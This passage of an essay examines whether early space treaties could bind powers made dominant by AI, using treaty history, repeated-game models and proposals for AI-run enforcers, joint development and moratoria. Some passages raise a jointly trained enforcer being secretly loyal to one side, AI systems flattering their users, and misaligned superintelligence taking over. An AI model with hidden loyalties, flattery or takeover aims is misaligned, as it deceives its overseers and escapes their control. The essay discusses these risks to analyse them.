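The record also depends on which cases are included. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned space-based missile defences long before anyone could build good ones. The United States withdrew in 2002 to pursue broader missile defences, and now plans to put interceptors in orbit. Including that treaty would make the record look worse. So would including proposals that never became treaties, such as the Soviet effort in the 1980s to ban weapons from space, which Barentine and Venkatesan recount. But some early norms may have worked so well that historians hardly discuss them.

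No one can observe what would have happened without a treaty, either. The superpowers might have kept nuclear weapons out of orbit anyway, since they saw little use for them there. But the ban may also have kept each side from building such weapons just in case the other did, which would be a benefit even though neither side much wanted them.

### Timing the rules and planning for their replacement

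How early a treaty is written seems to matter less than who joins and what they have to give up. The balloon ban came 12 years before the first bombing from an aeroplane, and the Moon Agreement came at least half a century before any large lunar mine, but neither kept the support of the most capable states. Prototypes already existed when the laser protocol was written, which made it possible to describe the banned weapon precisely. For space, narrow limits that leading countries could accept today, such as a ban on excluding others from a whole asteroid, therefore look more promising than a complete plan for sharing an asteroid's minerals.

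Detailed early rules also depend on forecasts. The 1982 seabed rules capped production in an industry that the drafters expected fairly soon, but it still hasn't started 44 years later. Governments could remove the caps in 1994 partly because no company was yet earning money from the old terms. A space agreement would likewise be easier to correct before companies earn money from its terms, provided that its members had a forum for amending it.

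Regular meetings can provide that. Sandler points out that the climate treaty has produced a large body of rules and guidance since 1992, while the core of space law has barely changed. Regular meetings under the Antarctic Treaty helped its members replace a plan for regulated mining with a ban in only three years. The Seabed Authority also meets every year, but its rules are still unfinished. Meetings help when the members broadly want the same thing, or when those who don't can accept being outvoted.

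Countries may be more willing to join an agreement if its terms are temporary. In 1964, the United States and its partners created Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. They did so under interim agreements, a year before Intelsat's first satellite flew. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and those terms took effect in 1973. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that making the first deal temporary helped to persuade other countries to join.

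That explanation is plausible, because the American member began with about 61% of the shares and other governments would have been reluctant to accept this permanently. Under the permanent agreements, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. But the partners also had a simpler reason to join, since the United States was the only Western country able to launch the satellites. The interim terms brought in allies and neutral countries, but the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network.

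What happens when temporary terms expire matters as much as how long they last. Intelsat's interim agreements stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them, so nobody could escape the rules by stalling the talks. The balloon ban expired in 1905, so governments that wanted bombers didn't have to do anything to end it. The Antarctic mining ban follows Intelsat's approach. Even after 2048, members can't lift it by a vote alone, because binding rules on mining must be in place first.

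## Whether early rules could bind actors made powerful by AI

The Antarctic mining ban, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and the seabed rules all applied to countries that could still hurt one another. Early space rules might instead have to bind a country or company that superintelligence had made far stronger than everyone else, and sceptics doubt that any rule could do so.

One argument against relying on early rules is that countries keep treaties mainly because they fear the consequences of breaking them: partners stop complying too, other governments stop trusting the offender, and in serious cases somebody may use force. A decisive strategic advantage removes all three deterrents, since a country that produces 99% of the world's output doesn't need its partners' compliance or good opinion and has little to fear from their armies. Rules for space would therefore hold only until somebody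 was able to take the solar system.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Freeing Thucydides* explains that a rising state can't bind its future self, so a declining rival has no reason to trust its promises and may prefer to fight while it still can. Forethought's 2026 paper arguing for early sharing deals accepts the problem. In it, Moorhouse writes that reputational damage and sanctions don't matter to a power that can win everything by breaking its word.

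The second step is the weakest. James Fearon argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even very advanced AI will not end the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons create. If he is right, the loser of an AI race could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities. That threat might protect the loser from conquest, but it would do much less to stop the winner from taking the asteroids. The winner could expand one mine at a time, and few leaders would believe a threat of nuclear war over a single mine.

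Powerful countries also sometimes hold back. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs then, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, so this is weak evidence that a country with nothing to fear would hold back.

### When one breach can win everything

A repeated game shows how much compliance depends on the chance to retaliate. In each round, two powers choose whether to respect a limit on space industry. Each gets R = 5 if both respect it and P = 1 if both break it. A power that breaks it while the other complies gets T = 9. After any breach, neither power cooperates again. Each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, with δ closer to 1 for a more patient power.

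Respecting the limit forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings T now and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Respecting it is at least as good when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 4/8 = 0.5 with these numbers. A power with δ = 0.9 gets 50 from respecting the limit and 18 from breaking it, so it respects the limit even without a court or police force.

If a single breach gives the breaker a permanent advantage, the breaker collects 9 in every later round too. The breach is then worth 9/(1 − δ), which is more than the 5/(1 − δ) from complying for every possible δ. Patience increases the temptation, because the gain from a breach rises from 40 for a power with δ = 0.9 to 400 for one with δ = 0.99.

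In practice, an actor usually couldn't be sure that a breach would be decisive. If a breach is decisive with probability q and otherwise brings the usual punishment, cooperation requires δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q).

| Chance that one breach is decisive | Patience (δ) needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% or more | No patience is enough |

An enforcement scheme therefore only has to keep the chance of a decisive breach low enough to deter an attempt, and the larger the prize, the lower that chance must be. If winning were worth 41 in each later round instead of 9, even an extremely patient power would break the limit for a one-in-ten chance of success.

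Risk aversion, however, gives powers a reason to keep an agreement. In Moorhouse's bargaining example with logarithmic utility, a power that had agreed to an even split would keep to it until its chance of taking everything passed about 92%. But if nothing keeps the two sides in balance, their odds will probably keep shifting until one side passes that threshold.

### Leaving the Outer Space Treaty

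A country made powerful by AI might be able to escape the Outer Space Treaty's rules legally. Article XVI lets any party withdraw with a year's written notice, without giving a reason. Other countries couldn't prevent this by tightening the treaty, because under Article XV an amendment binds only the parties that accept it.

Off-world industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold during the treaty's one-year notice period for withdrawal, while industry that doubled every year would only double. The leader would still have to obey the treaty during that year, but it could keep building because the treaty doesn't say how much use amounts to appropriation.

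No country has left the treaty so far, though some Americans want the United States to. The American Mind's *Space Law for a Space Republic* argues that the president could give notice of withdrawal without Congress's approval. It points out that neither Congress nor the courts objected when George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and that in *Goldwater v. Carter* the Supreme Court declined to rule on a president's power to end a treaty. However, only four of the nine justices in that case called the issue a political question that courts cannot decide. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) still describes the constitutional question as unresolved.

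It is no longer far-fetched that a major power would leave the Outer Space Treaty. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced the US exit from 66 international organisations and treaties, according to AFP's *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty, deepening global pullback* (2026). The Outer Space Treaty wasn't among them. In the 2026 transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, an American delegate promises to work "within this existing framework" and to discuss non-binding additions.

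Withdrawing from the treaty might not free a country from all its rules. Jakhu and Freeland (2018), in *A Vital Artery or a Stent Needing Replacement?*, explain that the ban on appropriation is widely considered customary international law, which binds countries whether or not they belong to a treaty. They add that custom is hard to prove, especially after a major space power has abandoned the underlying treaty. Sandler is more pessimistic and saw no viable way to make even widely accepted norms binding. Pennington (2026), in *I Will Make It Legal*, examines whether the treaty's core principles would outlive a withdrawal, drawing partly on the South China Sea. China has remained in the Law of the Sea convention while rejecting a 2016 ruling against its claims there, so a powerful country may defy a treaty without withdrawing from it.

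### Balanced growth with inspection

Moorhouse's first answer is to stop either side from gaining a decisive lead. The two powers would agree to grow in proportion to each other, and each would retaliate in small ways if the other grew too fast. This would restore a repeated game in place of a single, large temptation to break the rules. It works only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future.

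American and Soviet arms control worked roughly like this, with satellites and later inspectors checking the numbers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even limited defences, so each side remained open to retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a similar arrangement for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They consider sabotage relatively easy, but it would be harder against an industry scattered across hundreds of asteroids, which could rebuild itself from any surviving site.

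Existing space law provides little of the necessary inspection. Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, governments agree to report the nature, location and results of their space activities as far as is "feasible and practicable", which gives them wide discretion over what to disclose. The right to visit other countries' installations on the Moon doesn't extend to satellites around Earth, and it would not clearly cover solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

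Inspections would also have to be more frequent if AI made industry grow faster. Suppose two equal powers agree to stop expanding, and one starts building again as soon as the inspectors leave. If its industry doubles every year, it will be 19% larger than its rival's when the inspectors return three months later. If it doubles every month, it will be eight times as large.

Small differences in permitted growth also matter. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. If the two started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. The AI Futures Project's Plan A therefore limits robots as well as chips.

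Those limits would be hard to negotiate. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, says there is no obvious formula that both governments would accept. Equal limits per person would reduce China's present lead in robots, while limits based on the number each country already had would preserve it. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

Secrecy is the main way to cheat. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. Missing the same share of factories that copy themselves would be riskier. A hidden 1.5% of space industry would need only about six doublings to match the declared 98.5%, if the declared industry did not grow. Moorhouse concedes that a country might secretly build up the technologies needed to break away, which would make mutual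 deterrence fragile.

### Deals that come up for renewal

A second option is to agree on less at a time. A first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. Temporary terms may be easier to sign, as with Intelsat's interim agreements, especially for governments that don't fully trust their AI advisers. Moorhouse suggests that the Antarctic Treaty's provision for review after 30 years helped make the treaty possible.

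But the new terms would reflect the balance of power on the day of renewal. A country that had pulled ahead could demand most of what it had earlier agreed to share, and the other would lose much of its insurance. Both sides would also know the date in advance and might race to be stronger by then. In the repeated game, nobody can punish a breach in the last round, so both sides break the limit then. Each therefore has no reason to keep it in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the two sides never cooperate at all.

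Twenty years may also be far too long. If industry doubled every year, it would grow a millionfold over that period. A review after every three or four doublings would give either side less time to get far ahead, but if industry doubled every month, negotiations would be almost continuous.

Deals between rivals can fail even without an expiry date. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades but ended in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48% chance that its own deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year, and the deal would have a 14% chance of lasting 30 years. The risk might fall once the parties had working habits and better monitoring, or rise as one of them pulled ahead.

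### AI systems that carry out a promise

Governments might instead hand the decision to retaliate to a machine. A leader who has already lost may see no point in retaliating, and a rival who expects this won't be deterred. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system addressed this problem by allowing nuclear missiles to be launched even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Moorhouse thinks AI could handle retaliation much less crudely, answering a small breach with a small response.

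Each side could also install a system that would damage its own economy if it broke the deal. In the repeated game, the system would have to cut the breaker's payoff from 9 to at most 5 in every round, a loss of at least four-ninths. If the breaker thought it had an even chance of disabling the system first, the system would have to be able to destroy eight-ninths of the payoff.

Using an AI system to enforce a commitment works only if the other side can see that the commitment is real. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares this to a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws away the steering wheel. An AI system is much harder to check than a missing steering wheel, because a government could show inspectors one system and run another, or keep a secret way to switch it off. The same essay cautions that AI systems far more capable than people will not necessarily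 be better at making credible commitments.

A genuine device could be dangerous as well. An automatic system might misclassify an accident as a breach, and if no leader could switch it off, the error would cause real damage. A government that kept an off switch for such emergencies could also use it to cheat.

### A jointly built enforcer

People trust contracts with strangers partly because the state will punish whoever breaks them. *Freeing Thucydides* observes that the American states created such an enforcer when they gave a federal government control of their military power. Rival great powers have never trusted any institution that much. The essay argues that AI might change this, because an AI system in control of weapons could plausibly be guaranteed to follow fixed rules indefinitely.

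Moorhouse imagines the United States and China building an impartial military force, run by AI systems that both helped design. The force would need to be strong enough to defeat whichever side broke the deal, even as their economies grew. That strength would make it a tempting target, because anyone who captured it would gain a decisive strategic advantage without having to build one.

Moorhouse hopes joint design could make the system's motives tamper-proof and easy to verify. *Freeing Thucydides* is more cautious, noting that inspecting a model's weights doesn't show how it will behave and that one partner might subtly sabotage a jointly trained model. It argues, though, that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. That is a fair standard for most bargains, but here one side could lose everything if the system were secretly loyal to the other.

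Other stars would need a different arrangement because outside help against an aggressor would arrive too late. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes that news of a conquest might take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies, whose inhabitants might then leave the punishment to others. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent enforcer, or "nightwatchman". The nightwatchman would stay stronger than anyone in the new colony, prevent serious crimes such as seizing others' territory, and block any further probe that didn't carry a copy of itself.

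The proposal solves the problem of distance but makes safety depend on the enforcers' software. If every nightwatchman had the same design, one flaw could endanger every colony at once. If there were 100 independent designs, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was flawed. One flawed design would normally be much better than a flaw in all of them, but not if a single colony could destroy everyone else. The enforcers would also have to watch industry closely, and the first version of their rules could be hard to change. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the enforcer would keep to a narrow set of rules.

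### Developing the AI together

Joint development would address the problem earlier by preventing either power from having better AI than the other. Moorhouse cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop frontier AI together. Governments could also merge other functions until each depended on the other, as European Union members merged their trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. One aim of European integration was to make war between members less thinkable.

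The government hosting a shared laboratory could seize it. A partner could also copy the model's weights and continue developing it in secret, with a head start it might not have achieved alone. Splitting the weights or the computers between countries would reduce both risks. But even if no partner cheated, they would be equal only in AI. A partner with twice as many factories could still build twice as many robots with the same software, so a deal on space would need limits on industry too.

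Moorhouse expects these mechanisms to work better together and is "more hopeful than not" that they could sustain a great-power deal, though political leaders may find the AI-based ones too strange to trust. Timing may be the bigger problem. *Plan A by AI 2040* observes that AI enforcement will be weakest when the deal has to start. It projects reliable lie detectors for people and AI systems by 2037, so an official who refused a test would look suspicious. The reviewer puts the chance of this technology arriving in time at about 70%. Until it arrives, the two powers would have to rely on inspectors and threats.

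### Whether the AI 2040 plan is a deal

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, relies on inspectors and threats from the start. The United States and China open their data centres to each other, and each places some of its computers where the other can destroy them. Friedman mentions Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Either side can destroy the other's computing power if it is willing to lose its own.

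*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal, because it covers in detail how the two governments would watch and punish each other but includes almost nothing on how they would decide what to forbid. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI models to keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten until China gives way. The critic calls this process a channel for the well-informed use of force. Real agreements, such as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, are supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength.

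One of the scenario's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The writer argued that even without one, openness about research and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation. The critic answered that leaders would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite one from their main rival. For example, if China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States, it might gain by destroying everyone's chips.

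They also disagree about whether the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. The critic points out that radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know this, but the warning sign of a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who rarely agree. Submarines deter attack partly because an enemy can't find them, but Friedman adds that exposed data centres could tempt either side to strike first in a crisis, because each would fear losing the chance.

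The critic seems right that Plan A is mainly a channel for force, and the author's reply largely accepts this. Such a channel can still help prevent wars, which often start because governments misjudge each other's strength or intentions. But it doesn't answer the sceptic, because a contest of strength protects the weaker side only while it has some strength left. Friedman's main objection is that monitoring can reveal a breach without giving either country a reason to stay in the deal as power shifts.

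Agreements on space might have clearer warning signs than agreements on AI research. Other countries can see a rocket launch, and a large array of solar collectors is hard to hide. It would be harder to tell whether a mine had begun to copy itself, so a useful rule would have to define what counts as copying before anyone reached that point.

### What a rule can do without binding the winner

Advocates of early rules can accept much of the sceptic's argument and still want them, partly because an agreement that will probably fail may be worth making. A weak agreement does harm mainly when somebody relies on it. In Moorhouse's example, a contest at even odds is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units. If an agreement to split evenly has a 10% chance of holding, and the contest otherwise goes ahead as before, signing raises that value to 148. But if one side relaxes because it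 trusts the deal, and its chance of winning a renewed contest falls to 40%, signing leaves that side with the equivalent of 65.

A rule can also help other countries spot a violation while they can still respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that clearer law would make intervention against a grab more likely, and their point doesn't depend on the leader obeying the law. Suppose other countries could stop a rival's off-world industry until it reached one terawatt, and a rule required its owner to declare it and admit inspectors at 100 megawatts. The industry would have to double about 13 times between those two points. Other countries would have about 13 years to act if it doubled every year, a little over three years if every three months, and about 13 months if every month.

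Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty contains a weak version of this. A government that expects its own project to cause "potentially harmful interference" with others must consult them before going ahead, and a government worried about somebody else's project may ask for talks. The treaty doesn't require anyone to stop building during the talks. Barentine and Venkatesan add that it has no way to settle disputes definitively, though they still consider it the best option so far. A clearer threshold would help only if other countries were willing to act when someone crossed it. It could also make a false accusation more dangerous, or encourage a leader to build many sites of 99 megawatts each unless the rule counted them together.

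Before anyone becomes that powerful, treaties can affect conduct through domestic law. Jakhu and Freeland attribute the space industry's high safety standards mainly to the treaty's rules on state responsibility and liability, which give governments a reason to supervise companies. If a country withdrew, accident victims would face a heavier burden under ordinary international law, such as having to show that the government effectively controlled the company. National licensing laws would remain in force until lawmakers changed them, so a company that wanted to mine a whole asteroid might still need a licence after its government left the treaty.

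This wouldn't restrain a company that had captured its government, and political pressure can weaken the rules well before a company gains that much power. In 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a bill declaring that Americans could use space "without conditions or limitations", except where national security required them. The bill never became law. Barentine and Venkatesan argue that the US government is already retreating from its duty to supervise private operators.

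Early rules might matter most if AI systems are the ones carrying out a leader's orders. Some legal scholars want developers to train AI agents to refuse illegal orders. A leader who ordered millions of such agents to seize the asteroid belt would need their cooperation, just as earlier rulers needed soldiers and clerks. A clear rule against the seizure would give the agents grounds to refuse. The Outer Space Treaty bans appropriation but doesn't define it, so a skilled AI lawyer could find many ways to justify the order.

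The leader could still retrain the agents or change the law. An AI system that obeys whatever law is in force would refuse to help until the one-year notice period under Article XVI ended, and then comply. To prevent this, developers would have to train the system to keep following the old rule even after its government had lawfully abandoned that rule. That would give the people who write the rule today lasting power over everyone who comes later, including those with good reasons to change it.

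## Settling the rules now or leaving them until after the AI transition

AI systems trained to follow today's space law forever would preserve its mistakes. Some people therefore think governments should settle as little as possible before the AI transition and leave the rest to better-informed successors. People who argue this often fail to distinguish three choices. Governments could decide the final division of space now, for example by giving each country a fixed share of the asteroids. They could instead agree now to decide later and stop anyone from taking the asteroids in the meantime, or they could make no rule.

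Having no rule has a default outcome, even though it can look like the cautious option. In Forethought's August 2025 essay, MacAskill calls this outcome "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs space resources first keeps them indefinitely. He thinks it is reasonably likely and very unlikely to be the best way to allocate them.

As an invented example, suppose there are two possible ways to divide space, one worth 100 and the other 40, and nobody can yet tell which is which. Picking one now is worth 70 on average. After the AI transition, people would pick the better one nine times in ten, so waiting would be worth 94 on average. But if they wait, somebody may seize everything first, an outcome worth only 10.

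| Choice | Chance of a seizure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Divide space now | 20% | 58 |
| Agree now to decide later | 20% | 77 |
| Make no rule | 40% | 60 |

Economists call the gain from deciding later option value. It depends on keeping the option open, so waiting without a rule does much worse here than waiting with one. Dividing space now could still be best if rivals were much more likely to respect a division than a temporary ban. A division certain to hold would be worth 70, which is better than the ban if the ban has more than about a 29% chance of failing.

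### Why later decisions might be better

Governments that divided space today would not know what its resources could eventually be used for. Forethought's 2025 paper describes a scenario in which the discoveries of the past century all arrive in the decade after 1925, and argues that even people who tried hard to foresee them would have missed many of the most important ones. A mineral treaty signed in 1925 would probably have treated uranium as a by-product of radium mining that was useful for colouring glass.

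Some dangers may also be impossible to judge yet. Forethought's essay on putting an AI enforcer aboard every probe discusses vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If physics allows anyone to trigger it, letting thousands of independent colonies leave would be an irreversible mistake. The essay suggests it may be better to wait until technology is close to its limits, when people will know what the enforcers have to prevent.

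People know even less about what is worth doing with the stars. MacAskill asks whether an equal division should include future generations and digital people, whether some star systems should be nature reserves, and whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly. He says he has no good answers. He also expects almost all future beings to be digital, so a treaty that gave equal shares to living humans might leave out nearly everyone. Giving every digital mind a share would give the most to whoever copied themselves fastest. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a post on the EA Forum, argues for a long period of reflection before settlement, since whoever reaches space first could lock in present-day values.

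The 2025 paper sets out the sceptic's case against working on space law now. If superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, it will take over and no space treaty will matter. If it is aligned, it can help people write a better treaty than anyone could write today. Either way, the sceptic concludes, people working on space law now would do more good by working on alignment.

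Early rules would also reflect the interests of whoever is powerful now, and they might be irrelevant later. *On owning galaxies* ridicules the idea that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies, and doubts that property rights will survive superintelligence. If they do not survive, a careful division of the stars would be wasted work, but if they do, it could give today's rich and powerful a permanent advantage.

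### What waiting costs

Waiting to settle other stars would put very little territory out of reach. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach matter that is now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year, so the reachable volume shrinks by 3/16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5.5 billion. With ten billion reachable galaxies, that is about two galaxies a year, or around 180 over a century. If a century of thought made the remaining galaxies even one part in a million more valuable, the gain would equal the value of 10,000 galaxies.

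The risk of a disaster during the wait matters far more. If each year brought a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that settlers elsewhere would have survived, a century of waiting would carry a risk of about 9.5%. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander gives nuclear war and engineered pandemics as reasons not to delay advanced AI for too long. They are weaker reasons not to delay only space settlement, because people could use AI to make Earth safer in the meantime.

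Waiting could mean giving up much more within the solar system. MacAskill estimates that an agreement not to seize space resources would lower the ceiling on industrial growth about a billionfold. He counts this as an advantage, since it would help to slow a destabilising industrial explosion. Earth has room for about 13 doublings of energy production, so the agreement would start to limit growth after about 13 years if industry doubled every year, or after about 13 months if it doubled every month. Governments would then have a growing reason to break it.

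### When waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept in the 2025 paper that many problems can wait. For example, hiring more people to search for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better. But they argue that waiting fails if a problem arises before AI can help, if early precedents become hard to change, if preparations take years, or if the parties' bargaining positions change so much that they will no longer agree. These conditions apply differently to the three zones of space.

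| | Earth orbit | Solar system | Other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the problem arrive before AI help? | Yes, it is already here | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| Are precedents hardening? | Yes, through licences and radio rights | Partly, through mining laws | Only indirectly |
| Could talks take too long? | They already do | Yes, if industry doubles within months | Yes, unless a ban comes first |
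| Will bargaining positions change? | They largely have | Yes, perhaps completely | Yes, with control of the solar system |
| Could people correct a bad rule? | Usually | Only while several powers remain | Perhaps never |

Earth orbit meets all four conditions, but mistakes there are also the easiest to fix. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the number of active satellites grew tenfold between 2014 and 2024, or about 26% a year. Sandler finds that cooperation has declined since the original space race, while governments have begun to treat space as a place to fight wars. Governments can't wait for superintelligence before setting rules on traffic and debris. But operators replace satellites in low orbit about every five years, so governments can revise most licensing decisions. Debris in higher orbits is the main exception, because it can stay there for centuries.

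In the solar system, AI advice will probably come before large-scale industry, since factories lag behind research. But advice on how to share the asteroids won't make a country want to share them once it can take them all. That change in bargaining power is the main argument for settling the rules early. The argument from precedent has weakened since March 2025, when Forethought expected major new space agreements by around 2027. In *AI space race regulations required*, Tricco sees little political will for a new treaty and proposes that the UN space committee write guidelines on AI in space instead. National mining laws could still set precedents without a new treaty.

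Governments can decide later how to divide the stars, but they may need an early agreement not to send probes out before then. MacAskill thinks widespread space settlement may happen only a few years after people realise it is coming. The UN committee on outer space took about nine years to agree on voluntary guidelines for satellites. AI could draft a treaty in minutes, but leaders would still have to understand and trust it. According to "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), if events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

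The case for deferral also assumes that decision-makers will have good AI advice and listen to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials often choose advisers for their loyalty, that security rules keep the best models out of some government offices, and that an AI system might flatter its user or help only a small group. Plan A is the most detailed plan for a careful transition, but its own authors give it only a 5–20% chance of happening in some form. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan does happen. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance of getting through safely by that route, though there may be others.

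### Moratoria, expiry dates, triggers and reserved shares

Governments have several ways to delay dividing space without leaving it unregulated. The simplest is a moratorium, a temporary ban on an activity. The 2025 paper suggests banning missions beyond the solar system unless there is a high degree of international consensus. MacAskill adds a possible exception for missions that inspectors have verified to be scientific. Some exception would be necessary, since five NASA spacecraft, including the two Voyagers, are already leaving the solar system. But a scientific exception would also be the obvious loophole, because a one-kilogram payload designed to start a colony might look much like a scientific instrument.

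A law with an expiry date lapses unless it is renewed. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill suggests 20 years for new institutions, or a limit in "subjective" time, so that a law would end after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation. But a law with the second kind of limit could expire very soon. For example, a law might be set to expire after 20 years' worth of AI research, measured at the rate on the day it took effect. If research effort then grew 25-fold a year, as in the 2025 paper's projection, the law would last less than 16 months.

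An if-then rule imposes no restrictions until its trigger is met, which should make it easier to agree to. The 2025 paper suggests restrictions on taking off-world resources that start once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. It suggests elsewhere that, to tell when an intelligence explosion has begun, governments could watch for the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. AI companies would have most of the evidence that this had happened and might have reasons to deny it.

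The 1% trigger would also be hard to measure. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, put the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, already more than half of 1% of world output. But that figure includes satellite television and navigation services for people on Earth. A lunar factory that used everything it made to build more factories might sell nothing and never set off the trigger. Governments could instead measure power or equipment beyond Earth orbit. Even with a perfect measure, an off-world economy at 1% of the size of Earth's would catch up in fewer than seven doublings if Earth's didn't grow. If it doubled monthly, that would take under seven months, so members would have to agree on the restrictions beforehand.

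With a reserved share, governments allocate some resources and leave the rest for later. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, for example, proposes beginning with the nearest 1,000 light years. That region contains very roughly ten million stars, or one in 100 trillion of those within reach, so even a badly unfair first round would leave nearly all of them unallocated. People could also fix mistakes between rounds. However, whoever did well in the first round might be strong enough to dictate the second.

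The history of American radio shows why a reserve may work better than an expiry date. The Radio Act of 1927 limited broadcasting licences to three years and made applicants give up any claim to own a frequency, but regulators renewed almost all of the licences. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase proposed selling frequencies, an idea that people treated as a joke, according to Forethought's March 2026 essay on early deals. The first American auction, in 1994, raised more than $600 million. The government could hold it because it still had unassigned frequencies, while most broadcasters kept theirs without bidding.

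### How a temporary ban could last forever or reward a cheat

A moratorium that ends only by consensus may never end. If lifting it required the consent of 100 governments, and each independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be only 37%. A country with little hope of reaching space would have a strong incentive to hold out for payment. AI could make matters worse. The 2025 paper warns that automated enforcement could keep an agreement in force even after all its parties regretted it.

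A moratorium that expires by default, as the 1899 balloon ban did, has the opposite problem, because a country that wants to expand only has to stall. One compromise is to keep the moratorium in force but gradually lower the majority needed to end it, perhaps from near-unanimity to two-thirds after 20 years. Countries likely to lose from expansion would then know they couldn't block it forever, and might bargain sooner.

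Cheating is a more serious danger, because a ban holds back only those who obey it. If one member secretly gained a lead of three doublings, a rival could catch up by launching eight times as much equipment, but only if it had the rockets and factories ready. A ban on launches is therefore safer if members may keep preparing to launch. The agreement should also release all other members as soon as one breaks it, and deny the offender legal title to anything it took.

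Preparing would also make the race faster if the ban collapsed. Kokotajlo has the same worry about AI. He told Rodriguez and Cox that if a deal to slow down failed after several years, companies might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. He would therefore have the parties destroy data centres built after the deal if it broke down. In space, this would mean destroying the rockets and factories that let honest members catch up with a cheat, so governments would have to choose between a slower race and a stronger deterrent against cheating.

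### Delay and early deals

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who wrote the 2025 paper together, differ on what to settle before the AI transition, but their positions are partly compatible. MacAskill wants to postpone large-scale extraction and settlement in space, along with permanent rules on how people may use what is there. Moorhouse wants to allow some binding deals before the transition, and is most interested in one that guarantees each great power a share, which need not include rules on how to use it. Such a deal could even serve MacAskill's aim of keeping options open, by preventing a single winner.

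MacAskill doesn't expect the world to choose delay, so he also recommends work on better ways to allocate resources. Moorhouse thinks some deals can only be made early, because they depend on nobody knowing how things will turn out.

But guaranteed shares and provisional rules conflict in one way. A guaranteed share is good insurance only if the loser can still rely on it after losing, whereas a provisional rule is useful because people can change it. A treaty could make a small minimum share permanent, perhaps the 1% that already brings much of the benefit in Moorhouse's bargaining example, and reserve the rest for a later decision. If the reserve later failed, the minimum share might still survive.

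### Guardrails on early deals

Moorhouse designed most of his safeguards for deals between individuals, who might sign away a fortune before understanding its value. If people spent all of the world's roughly $400 trillion of wealth on the ten billion reachable galaxies, each would cost $40,000. An equal share for each of eight billion people would be one and a quarter galaxies, worth $50,000 at that price. Many people might sell, then bitterly regret it if advanced medicine let them live long enough that they could have used their share.

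He suggests capping what anyone can stake, for example at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The cap would have to cover all of a person's deals combined, because someone who lost 10% of what remained in each of ten deals would have only 35% left. Alternatively, society could cap how much any one person or group may own, which would also stop a few buyers from collecting everyone else's claims.

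A 10% cap on a great-power deal would rule out an even split, because the winner could promise the loser no more than a tenth. It would still preserve about 87% of the utility gain in Moorhouse's example. A cap therefore limits the damage from a foolish deal while giving up fairly little of the gain, provided that governments are as risk-averse as he assumes.

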